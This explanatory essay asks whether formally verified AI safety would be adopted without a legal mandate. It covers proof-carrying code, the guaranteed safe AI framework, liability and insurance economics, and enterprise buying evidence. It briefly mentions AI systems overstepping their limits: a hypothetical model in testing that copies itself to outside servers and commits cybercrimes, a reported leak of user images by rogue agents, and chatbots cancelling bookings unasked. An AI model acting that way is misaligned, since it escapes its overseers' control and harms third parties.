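# Market-failure arguments that verified AI safety will not be adopted voluntarily

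## Verified AI and the argument that the market will not buy it

Verified AI is an AI system, or a component or output of one, that comes with a machine-checked proof of a stated safety property. Some AI researchers think that powerful systems should have such proofs, and a few of them want a legal mandate to verify a system before selling or using it. The case for a mandate is partly economic, since verification could work and still go unused if developers will not pay for proofs voluntarily and customers will not ask for them.

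The argument that the market will not buy verified AI is harder to assess than it looks, because the term covers very different products, from banking software that has been proved correct to a proved guarantee about everything a chatbot might ever do. Banking software is the easier case to start with.

### Proving a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets a written specification. The specification is the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Suppose a bank wants a program that handles withdrawals and never lets an account fall below zero. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, the program and its specification could look like this:

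```
method Withdraw(balance: int, amount: int) returns (left: int)
  requires 0 <= balance && 0 <= amount
  ensures  0 <= left <= balance
{
  if amount <= balance { left := balance - amount; }
  else                 { left := balance; }
}
```

The "requires" line states what the program may assume, and the "ensures" line states what must be true when it finishes. The proof has two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the program subtracts it, so the result is at least zero, and since the amount is not negative, the result is no larger than the balance. If the amount is larger, the program leaves the balance unchanged, and the balance was already at least zero. The proof covers every pair of whole numbers, whereas a tester could try a million withdrawals and still miss the one that fails.

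But it covers only what the specification states. A program that set every account to zero would also pass, because zero is neither negative nor larger than the balance. To rule that out, the bank has to add a line requiring the program to subtract exactly the amount withdrawn.

Dafny can find this proof unaided. Larger programs need human help, and for decades that help took a great deal of work. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the most forceful call for verified AI, credits the proofs about seL4, a small operating-system kernel, to "gargantuan effort". Checking a finished proof is much easier. The paper cites a checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An unreliable AI can therefore write both the program and the proof, provided that people trust the checker and have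 read the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro build their whole scheme on proof-carrying code, an idea from the computer scientist George Necula in the 1990s, in which a program travels with its own proof and the machine that receives it checks the proof before running the program.

### Adding the world

The withdrawal program changes one number, but a system that drives a car or designs a molecule changes things outside the computer, so a proof about its effects needs a mathematical account of how the outside world responds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework with three parts. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. The verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.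 The paper's seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

One example is a machine that synthesises DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier must show that, for a given order, the risk of harmful use stays below a chosen bound.

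As the example suggests, the guarantee can be either a proof that a violation never happens or a proved upper limit on its probability. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with improvised testing at level 1 and a sound bound on the probability of failure at level 9, and they ask for at least level 8. They also state that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error probability of one in ten thousand per step, the guarantee falls to about 90 percent over a thousand steps. Critics doubt that anyone can write adequate specifications and world models for open-ended settings.

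### Three things a developer could sell

The cheapest product is software that an AI wrote, with a proof about the program rather than the AI. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, calls the method "vericoding". A person writes the specification, and the AI writes the code and the proof. In tests that Tegmark reported in November 2025, AI systems managed this for 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. When the code already existed and only the proof was missing, success had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. Tegmark's group was also verifying the messaging app Signal. Verified software had held up in the field even before AI helped, and its main limit has been the labour of writing proofs. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British government research programme, recalls that the American military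 agency DARPA put verified components into a manned helicopter and had skilled attackers try to break them, without success.

A more ambitious product is a proved controller, or "gatekeeper", around an AI in a bounded domain. The idea comes from the first thesis of the same programme, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a workflow in which advanced AI models help human experts write a world model and a specification for, say, a power grid. Other copies search for a proof that a controller keeps the grid within bounds, and a small, verified checker inspects the result. The controller is a neural network trained partly to be easy to verify, and a simpler backup takes over whenever verification fails.

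Engineers already write specifications for automatic controllers routinely, and they have built world models by hand for aircraft, but the full gatekeeper was still a research project in 2026. Ammann concedes that an exact proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and looks instead to learned certificates. These are mathematical functions that are hard to find but easy to check, and the existence of one implies that the system behaves as required. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) redirected the programme towards general tools, and the programme now addresses cybersecurity first and physical control later.

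The last product is a guarantee about the behaviour of a general model, such as a guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Nothing like it is on sale in 2026. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on endless facts about the person and the world, and that people disagree about what counts as harm. One could instead require that the model never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then someone would have to read beliefs out of a neural network reliably. Tegmark and Omohundro would use language models to discover algorithms, then deploy ordinary verified code in place of the models. They do not propose to verify the models, whose inner workings they consider "far too messy". Ammann's long list of possible applications, which runs from cryptographic libraries to clinical trials, includes no general-purpose model.

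These differences affect how much a buyer gains from paying for verification. A company is itself the victim when an unproved program lets a thief in, so it has a selfish reason to pay for proved software. A grid operator loses revenue in a blackout, but most of the loss falls on everyone connected to the grid. If a general model could help somebody release a virus, nearly all of the benefit of a guarantee that it would not do so would go to people who never bought the model. The argument that the market will fail is therefore strongest for a general model with such a guarantee, but customers can't be blamed for not buying one because none exists.

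### The argument in numbered steps

The argument uses three terms from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. According to an essay in Noema, AI companies that do not bear the costs of the harms they cause feel freer to take risks. Information asymmetry exists when one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot observe, as when a seller knows how carefully it tested a product and the buyer does not. A market failure is an outcome in which buyers and sellers pass up something whose total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost.

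To illustrate the last definition with invented numbers, suppose a proof costs $10 million and saves the developer and its customers $4 million in expected losses. They will not buy it. If the proof would also save strangers $20 million, the total benefit is $24 million and the refusal is a market failure. If it would save strangers only $3 million, the total is $7 million and they were right to refuse. In both cases, outside economists see only that nobody bought the proof.

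The argument for a mandate then runs as follows.

1. Verifying an AI system costs money and time.
2. The main benefit goes to third parties, who do not pay for it.
3. Buyers cannot tell a well-verified system from a badly verified or unverified one, so they will not pay extra for it.
4. Developers who skip verification gain on those who do not, because they ship sooner and charge less.
5. Comparable markets, above all the market for secure software, underinvested for decades under similar conditions.
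6. Therefore only a mandate will bring adoption.

Cost and third-party benefit are enough by themselves to produce the $24 million failure above. Buyers' ignorance and competitive pressure would make it worse, and could cause problems even where the customer is the one harmed. The history of software is evidence that the mechanism operates in practice. The word "only" in the conclusion needs a separate defence, since there are other ways to change what developers pay for. The Noema essay, for example, proposes making AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

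### Who asserts which step

No prominent advocate of verified AI states all six steps. The full argument is reconstructed from remarks that different people made for different purposes, and at least one step appears in none of those remarks.

Both sides agree that verification is expensive. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, observe that a costly safety measure creates an incentive to disregard it, and they call the burden a "safety tax". Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, argues that more developers should adopt formal verification and blames low adoption on a shortage of qualified specialists, which AI may soon relieve. That shortage makes proofs expensive, but a high price does not show that developers are wrong to neglect them.

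Russell comes closest to the point about third parties. In written testimony to the US Senate, he noted that OpenAI advised its users to avoid high-stakes uses, but objected that many users may have little interest in preventing risks to others (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). That autumn he proposed, by the same logic, that regulators pull an offending system from the market and fine its developer 10 percent of annual revenue, which would put the risk on the company and give it a "huge incentive" to design safely (Fortune, 2023). Tegmark and Omohundro use the word "externalities", but in a passage about rivalry between human groups that AI might amplify, which they propose to address with a network of machine-enforced contracts.

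Advocates of verified AI strongly emphasize competitive pressure. Tegmark and Omohundro open with companies racing to build AI that matches human abilities, and doubt that the regulations then in draft could withstand the pressure. Russell has continued to warn about the race, and *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports a recent version of his warning. NDTV reported that at a summit in India the same year, Russell recounted a private conversation in which the head of an AI company said that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. If the account is accurate, at least one chief executive thinks that the industry will not restrain itself. But the remark is second-hand and concerns safety in general, so it is not direct evidence that companies would decline to buy proofs of safety.

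The claim that buyers cannot recognise good verification has no direct source in the literature on verified AI. Tegmark and Omohundro stress nearly the opposite, that anybody can check a proof easily. Ammann's 2026 thesis comes closest. It notes that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it, and that an outsider needs good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system on offer. Ammann treats this as a problem for engineers and institutions to solve, so the argument that it stops customers from paying has to come from the economics of information.

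The historical step is only slightly stronger. Tegmark and Omohundro mention embarrassing flaws in basic software and the launch code of eight zeros that supposedly protected American nuclear missiles for 15 years. These are good examples of bad security, but they do not show that better security would have been worth its price. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges instead. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 percent. They credit the improvement to deeper theoretical understanding, not to a law.

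Tegmark and Omohundro want the strictest mandate. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that its machines refuse any code without a proof of compliance. They compare this to the US Food and Drug Administration, which gives drug companies a reason to pay for clinical trials, and they think the mandate would likewise create the investment that the market has not. In his testimony, Russell also imagines hardware that runs nothing without a proof of safety, but he says researchers will first have to develop provably safe AI, "which can then be mandated". Until then, developers have no accepted template to comply with. When The New World reports Russell's demand for "proof of safety" before deployment, the comparison is with the regulation of other dangerous technologies, where "proof" usually means adequate evidence and not a theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues make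 the mildest proposal, that developers should bear the burden of demonstrating safety above some threshold of risk. They do not claim that only a law would make developers do this.

### Advocates who expected customers

Several of the same people thought verified AI could sell. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis quotes the pessimistic view that "no one would really use them" as a claim for the programme to refute. The plan was to deploy a gatekeeper in an area such as grid balancing or supply chains, where reliability is very valuable and ordinary AI is not reliable enough. A demonstration in a market worth billions of pounds was then meant to change minds about the whole approach.

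Dalrymple backed this with a small game-theoretic model. Two players each choose between racing ahead with ordinary AI and using powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The safe route earns a fraction α₀ of the unconstrained profit for T years and the full profit afterwards. With a yearly discount factor γ, the share of total value that it preserves is

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

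At Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33 percent, earning 16.9 percent of the profit for ten years and all of it afterwards preserves about 66 percent of the value. The thesis puts the players' current perception at 30 years and 3 percent, which makes the game a "deadlock", in which they do not want to cooperate. After a successful programme they would perceive 13 years and 6 percent, and the game would become a "stag hunt", in which each player does best to choose the safe route if the other does too.

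The formula gives 23 percent of the value preserved before the change and 54 percent after it. Almost all of that improvement comes from the shorter wait. If the wait fell to 13 years but the profit stayed at 3 percent, the figure would still be 52 percent. Commercial value therefore has little effect on the model's result, though it might still help persuade people in practice. A stag hunt also has a second stable outcome, in which both players race because each expects the other to.

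Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who both co-wrote the 2024 framework, make a plainer commercial case in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ammann says many businesses already struggle to use AI because they cannot get the robustness their clients expect. Both guests like the idea of a standard that leaves companies free to innovate as long as they meet it. Ammann adds that developers could reuse a world model and a specification once they had built them, whereas they must repeat tests for every new AI model. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about cost, and hope that guaranteed safe AI can remain competitive with AI that has no guarantees.

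By May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international consensus on gatekeepers was less likely than it had seemed in 2024, but still expected that commercialisation might drive adoption of the verified products the programme funds, starting with secure software.

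## Catastrophic harm that developers do not pay for

An AI catastrophe is an extreme externality because most of its victims never bought the product. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sorts AI accidents by whether they harm customers or third parties. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's platform, the client can sue or go elsewhere, so the developer already has commercial reasons to prevent such bugs. If a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes, the victims may never have dealt with the developer. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that market pressure does much less to prevent this second kind of accident.

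### How much a developer will spend

Suppose a developer chooses its yearly safety spending, s, to make the following sum as small as possible:

s + a·p(s)·L

L is the size of a possible harm, and a is the share of that loss that the developer bears. The chance that the harm happens in a given year is p(s), which falls as the developer's spending on safety, s, rises. Since somebody bears every dollar of the harm, the best level of spending for society is the one the developer would choose if a were 1.

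An extra dollar of spending reduces the developer's expected loss by a·|p′(s)|·L, where |p′(s)| is the amount by which that dollar lowers the probability. The developer stops spending when the reduction is worth exactly one dollar, which happens when

|p′(s)| = 1/(aL).

A sensible developer buys the most effective precautions first, so each further dollar reduces the risk by less and |p′(s)| shrinks as s grows. A smaller a makes the right-hand side larger, so the developer stops spending sooner even though the danger is the same.

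Suppose, using invented numbers, that verification costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Society's expected yearly loss falls from $1 billion to $100 million, a gain of $900 million, which is far more than the cost. But if the developer's own losses stop at $50 billion, so that a is 0.05, its expected yearly loss falls only from $50 million to $5 million. The developer declines because its $45 million gain is less than the $200 million cost. To accept, it would have to bear at least 200/900 of the harm, or about $222 billion.

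Safety spending need not be all or nothing. If every $200 million cuts the risk tenfold, and smaller sums cut it along the same curve, the developer's best choice looks like this:

| Share of the loss borne (a) | Yearly spending | Remaining yearly chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $212 million | 1 in 11,500 |
| 0.5 | $152 million | 1 in 5,800 |
| 0.2 | $72 million | 1 in 2,300 |
| 0.05 | nothing | 1 in 1,000 |

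The developer in the 0.2 row would turn down the full $200 million package, which is worth only $180 million to it, but would spend $72 million on something less thorough. A developer with a low value of *a* may therefore do real safety work and still reject verification.

The calculation also omits a benefit that the developer cannot collect. Trout notes that formally verifiable guarantees for powerful AI would take exploratory research, which tends to have large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to rivals. If three competitors could copy the method and cut their own risks equally, society's gain before costs would rise to $3.6 billion, but the developer that paid for the research would still gain $45 million.

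### Losses that stop when the money runs out

One reason for the $50 billion limit is bankruptcy. A company that owes more than it owns can pay only what it has. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that somebody with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of damage the same as one that causes $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

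Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but limited liability normally prevents courts from seizing their other property to pay its victims, even if the shareholders are rich. It also protects parent companies, so a firm worth trillions of dollars could in principle limit its losses by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary worth $50 billion. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and pursue the owners, which Shavell lists as a possible remedy.

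Shavell's result under strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, follows the same pattern as the table above. Companies with very few assets take no care, and above a certain threshold, companies with more assets take more care. They also take up dangerous activities too readily. Suppose releasing an AI system is worth $250 million a year, all of it to the developer. Even with verification, the release costs society $300 million, counting the proof and the remaining risk, so the system should not be released. But the developer faces an expected loss of only $50 million if it skips verification, so it releases the system.

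A negligence rule gives companies a stronger incentive to take care, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. Shavell shows that under this rule companies start taking full care at a lower level of assets. The difference is small in the example. Verification would save the developer its whole expected liability of $50 million instead of $45 million, and the level of assets at which the developer would accept verification falls from $222 billion to $200 billion. The developer would also need to expect a court to treat a machine-checked proof as part of proper care.

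However, limited assets also make care slightly cheaper, because a company cannot lose in court the money it has already spent on precautions. Trout, following Shavell, points out that this effect matters little when the accident is improbable. Here it is worth 1 in 10,000 times $200 million, or $20,000.

Insurance could in theory give developers an incentive to verify. A fair premium for the whole $1 trillion would be $1 billion without verification and $100 million with it, so an insured developer would save $900 million in premiums by verifying. But Shavell shows why a judgment-proof company would not want the policy. Someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Insurers could not supply such a large policy either. Trout estimates that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than $20 billion of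 cover, and describes the economy as largely uninsured against catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

How far this applies to real AI developers depends on their wealth, which has changed quickly. In 2025 Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, close to the limit in the example. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion in a stock market listing and had warned investors of safety risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reported that by early December the listing and a private placement had raised $119.5 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and that OpenAI was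 seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

A company worth $1.5 trillion would accept verification in the example if it expected the disaster to cost it just 15 percent of its value. A collapse in the share price would give its owners the same incentive as paying damages, even though it compensates nobody. A shortage of assets therefore no longer explains why a leading developer would refuse to guard against a $1 trillion harm, though it could still explain a smaller developer's refusal.

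Trout had already reached a similar conclusion from the 2025 figures, and called it a surprise. It conflicted with Trout's own *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposed a legal cap on AI developers' liability, modelled on the one for nuclear power, partly on the ground that solvency already limits what developers can pay.

### Harms that courts cannot trace or compensate

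A rich developer may still expect not to pay for the harm it causes. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan separate injurers who cannot pay from those who are not caught, two groups that earlier writers had often treated as one. The distinction matters for AI because wealth solves only the inability to pay. If victims can prove who caused a harm in only one case out of four, lawsuits make a developer expect to pay for at most a quarter of the harm, however much money it has.

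A developer's responsibility for a harm could be difficult to prove. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their risk management private. The company that trained the model may also share responsibility with the company that built an application on it, the one that deployed the application, and the user.

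Delay weakens the incentive further. Suppose the developer could pay the full $1 trillion, but has only a one-in-four chance of being liable and, if liable, would pay ten years from now. If it discounts future losses at 8 percent a year, verification is worth about $104 million to it today, so it declines to verify. Society would also discount the delay, but probably at a lower rate. At 2 percent, its $900 million gain is worth about $740 million today. The share that the developer bears is therefore about 0.14, even with no risk of bankruptcy.

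Making the model developer liable does not necessarily fix this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a market in which one company provides a model and another builds on it. Extra liability for the provider encourages safety investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces what the companies can invest. Which effect is larger depends on the nature of the costs. The provider might also pass on the cost of its liability by charging higher access fees.

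Lawsuits cannot make developers pay for the largest harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too extreme for compensation to be feasible. In a post for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil calls a risk "uninsurable" if the harm would be so large that nobody could enforce an award of damages. In the most extreme case, no court would be left to award them. Weil argues in a Noema essay that once a potential harm is large enough to exhaust the company's assets and insurance, making it larger does not affect the company's finances.

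If the possible harm in the example rises from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, society's gain from verification rises from $900 million to $90 billion. The developer with $50 billion still gains $45 million, and its share of the loss drops from 0.05 to 0.0005. A company worth $1.5 trillion could gain at most $1.35 billion. That would be enough to pay for this proof, but the company would have little reason to pay for a much more expensive one, however many lives depended on it.

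Governments could further reduce the share of the harm that developers pay for by rescuing a company they consider too important to fail. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) raises this possibility for AI companies that critical sectors come to depend on. It also says the evidence is mixed on whether such protection makes companies more reckless.

### Evidence about real developers

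The International AI Safety Reports come closest to an agreed expert account of these incentives. About a hundred specialists contributed to each edition, with advisers nominated by some thirty governments. The 2025 edition classes many potential harms from AI as externalities, like those of pollution and tobacco, and argues that companies tend to spend too little on precautions because the cost is immediate while the benefits are uncertain and lie in the future. The 2026 edition lists market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. It states that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and gives the example of AI-generated intimate images, whose victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

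In the earlier edition, Bengio concedes that "direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are currently lacking" and relies on economic theory and research on other industries. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still write that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised", but don't estimate how far their spending falls short. They report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence about how well these work over the long term. The reports therefore support the mechanism as plausible but don't establish its size, and neither edition's discussion of these incentives covers demand for proofs specifically.

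Other evidence is indirect. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 percent of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. The survey recorded opinions and didn't compare what companies spend on safety with what that spending would achieve. Studies of environmental liability are more useful. Trout reports that they found strong evidence that companies with limited assets take less care, so the prediction holds in at least one field where companies can cause more damage than they can pay for.

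*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collects notorious cases in which companies knew that their products caused harm and sold them anyway. Tobacco companies continued to market cigarettes after their own research had linked them to cancer. According to the paper, Ford calculated that lawsuits over exploding fuel tanks in its Pinto car would cost less than a recall. A drug company promoted OxyContin aggressively despite knowing of its addiction risks. These cases show that managers sometimes reason as the formula predicts. But Grey and Segerie chose them because they went badly, so they are not evidence of how often managers reason this way. Companies that can neglect paying customers can presumably neglect strangers too, but because most of the victims were customers, the cases do not show whether companies take less care when the harm falls on third parties.

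### What developers still have to lose

AI developers' own interest in avoiding a catastrophe has very little effect in the formula. That interest is real, because their staff would suffer too, and their leaders say so publicly. But if a $1 trillion harm fell evenly on 340 million Americans, each would lose about $2,900. The staff of a developer with 5,000 employees would bear about $15 million of the total, which raises a from 0.05 to 0.050015.

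If the risk is extinction, a developer's employees also have a stake in preventing it, but not a large enough one to justify verification. Suppose the same verification cut the yearly chance of human extinction by the same amount, and each employee valued their own life at $10 million, close to the figures that American regulators use. The reduction would be worth $9,000 a year to each employee and $45 million to all 5,000 together. That equals the shareholders' gain in the original example, bringing the total to $90 million. This is a substantial private motive, and it could be enough to justify a cheaper precaution. But the employees are fewer than one in a million of the people at risk, so their stake is close to zero as a share of the total harm.

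Caring about other people could have a much larger effect. If the people who run the company count a stranger's loss of one dollar as 20 cents of their own, a rises from 0.05 to 0.24. Verification becomes worth $216 million to them, and they buy it. Trout makes a related criticism of the standard judgment-proof model, which assumes that a company cares only about its current financial assets. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against a major accident.

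Ethical concern could therefore lead developers to buy verification, contrary to the prediction that nobody will. But only complete impartiality would bring a to 1, and shareholders or competitors may not share the concern. Leaders must also judge the danger correctly, and Trout suspects that young, investor-backed industries attract overconfident founders. A founder who thinks a disaster is one-tenth as likely as it really is will spend as if a were one-tenth as large, even if they care sincerely about the harm.

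Reputational damage from a small, visible accident can push a above 1. If a failure does $1 billion of damage and drives away customers worth $3 billion, some of whom move to a rival, the developer loses more than society does. Bengio notes that the long-term harm from losing users' trust might give companies a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests. But the value of a $50 billion company already includes its reputation, so when a catastrophe wipes out the whole $50 billion, the loss of reputation adds nothing further to a.

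Developers have more reason to pay for verification if it prevents the failures their customers notice as well as rare catastrophes. Suppose a scandal would cost the developer $5 billion, and verification also cuts the yearly chance of one from 4 percent to 2 percent. That is worth another $100 million, which brings the developer's gain to $145 million, as if a had risen to 0.16. The developer still declines to verify, but by a much smaller margin. A proof that prevents only a rare catastrophe would not bring this extra gain. Trout argues that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt the reputation of the whole industry, so part of the damage from a serious accident would also fall on the developer's rivals.

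## AI failures that customers already pay to avoid

A travel agency's AI chatbot could tell a customer the wrong cancellation terms, show one customer another's passport details, cancel bookings without being asked, or insult people under the agency's brand. The agency would then pay refunds and lose business, so it has a selfish reason to pay more for a safer chatbot. Because these harms fall on the parties to the transaction, the premise that safety mainly benefits third parties is weak here. Similar harms also affect people who deal with AI developers directly. Fortune reported in September 2026 that rogue OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

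The developer of the agency's AI model may never hear from the agency's customers, and their complaints affect it only by changing what the agency will pay for the model. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a theoretical paper from October 2026 that also uses the example of travel agencies, Nikita Tsoy works out how much of the incentive reaches the developer.

### How accident costs reach the developer

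In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The firms bear all the costs of accidents, such as lost reputation and fines. Everyone maximises profit, and they move in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety data to train the model on.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety data of its own to add.
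4. The firms compete by choosing how much to sell.

An agency's cost per sale is

a + b/N^β, where N = k + n^ρ.

The provider has n safety data and the agency has k of its own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because data that the provider collects for everyone helps less with any one agency's tasks. N is the effective amount of safety data behind the chatbot. The cost would fall to a with unlimited data. The parameter b is the size of the accident costs that more data could remove, and β sets how fast they shrink.

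Each agency adds data until the last piece saves only as much as it costs, which happens when

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

The price of a unit of the agency's data is λ, and the agency's profit rises by A when its cost per sale falls by one unit. If the provider's data already reaches this level, the agency adds no data.

Competition raises A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals, and it ignores the profit that they lose. If the agencies acted together to maximise the industry's profit, they would count that loss and spend less on safety. The competitive value of A exceeds the industry's value by a factor of

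(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ),

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With five agencies, and γ at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If β is 1, the agencies end up with 1.9 times as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit. This doesn't mean that extra competitors always make chatbots safer. More rivals leave each agency with fewer sales to protect, and in the model each one's target for N falls.

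The provider has a weaker incentive. It bears no accident costs, so it gains from safety only by charging higher fees. As long as the agencies still add their own data, better training by the provider saves every agency some of that expense. The provider captures only part of the saving, because it has already paid for the training when bargaining starts and each agency negotiates alone. With equal bargaining power, flat subscription fees and ρ at 0.5, the provider collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. Fees per token (a unit of text that the model processes) raise the agency's cost of every sale and reduce the figure to about an eighth in the five-agency example.

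The agencies would all gain if they jointly paid the provider to do more training, but they do not do this when each bargains separately. Their customers may not notice the difference, because the agencies make up the shortfall, each paying for work that the provider could have done once for everybody. This makes the chatbots less safe only if the ideal amount of training by the provider exceeds what the agencies would reach on their own.

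A proof about a shared model would be this kind of work. All five agencies could use it, but a provider that expected to recover only part of its value might not pay for it. This provides some case for intervention even when no third party is at risk. Tsoy finds that in markets as competitive as the one in the example, a moderate minimum standard for the provider increases the combined gains of companies and consumers whenever the agencies do some safety work of their own. A standard that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. A subsidy avoids that risk but requires funding.

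Uncompensated harm can also reverse the conclusion that the agencies collect too much safety data. In the five-agency example, they collect about 9 percent more than would maximise the sum of profits and consumers' gains, but that sum omits uncompensated harm from accidents. Tsoy accounts for such harm to consumers in an appendix. If better training could remove all of it, the formulas imply that the agencies would collect too little data once accidents caused more than about 22 cents of uncompensated harm for every dollar they cost the agencies. The same arithmetic would apply to harm to strangers. For comparison, a $1 trillion disaster caused by a developer with $50 billion to lose would leave $19 uncompensated for every dollar the developer bears.

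Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. It leaves out catastrophic risk, including disasters of that kind. It assumes that the firms are alike and that AI does not let one of them drive the others out. Tsoy does not estimate γ, ρ or bargaining power for any real market, so the figures above only illustrate the mechanism. Because the companies in the model buy safety a little at a time, the model does not show whether they would pay a large fixed cost for a proof that removes one kind of failure completely.

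### Whether customers reward reliable suppliers

At least on paper, business customers can quickly punish an unreliable AI supplier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that businesses paying by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of the $16.28 billion Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. According to the company's prospectus, many customers can use less or leave with little or no notice, though Anthropic has been moving some of them to fixed multi-year contracts.

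Changing AI suppliers is harder than executives expect. In a survey by the software company Zapier, published in the trade magazine Pipeline, 89 percent of executives believed they could change suppliers within four weeks, but 58 percent of those who had tried said that the move failed or took much more effort than they expected. Only 6 percent of leaders could drop their main supplier without any disruption. Zapier sells tools for connecting different software, so it benefits from worries about dependence on one supplier.

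When companies do switch, safety does not seem to be the main reason. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, reports that 55 percent of chief information officers have changed language models at least once, mainly to cut costs. This is also a vendor's survey, but the result does little to help anyone sell safety. Companies may still want reliability, since they might first rule out models that make too many mistakes and then buy the cheapest of the rest.

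Business customers also withdraw AI products that disappoint them. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74 percent of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. However, high running costs can lead to a rollback as easily as bad behaviour can.

Anthropic is the most plausible case of a supplier that gained sales through safety. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed large companies and found that Anthropic's share had grown faster than any other leading developer's since May 2025, and that 44 percent of enterprises were using its models in production. The data firm Yipit put the figure near 55 percent, based on a separate panel of about 1,000 companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and what businesses want,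 because "businesses value trust and reliability".

That is a seller's explanation of its own success, though a customer's evaluation offers some support. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that the software company GitLab evaluated Anthropic's model Claude and singled out its ability to limit "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". But Claude is also good at writing code, and none of these figures separates sales won through safety from sales won through skill. Trust can also mean little more than familiarity. eWeek's *OpenAI Still Leads in Enterprise AI Arms Race* reports that 65 percent of companies prefer a supplier they already use when they can, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing.

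Anthropic is also the closest thing to a case of lost sales. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slow growth to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models, problems with how long its Fable model retains data, and a strong rival from OpenAI. If that is right, customers do react to how a supplier handles their data. But this is one commentator's interpretation, sales still grew rapidly, and the explanation doesn't separate the effect of data handling from that of ordinary product quality.

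There is reasonable evidence that businesses care whether AI works for them and much weaker evidence that they choose suppliers by safety, but none of this evidence shows that they pay extra for proof that a system is safe.

### Safe for the buyer, safe for everyone else

Advocates of a mandate can accept all of this but argue that a product can work reliably for its buyer and still endanger other people. The strength of that argument depends on the kind of failure.

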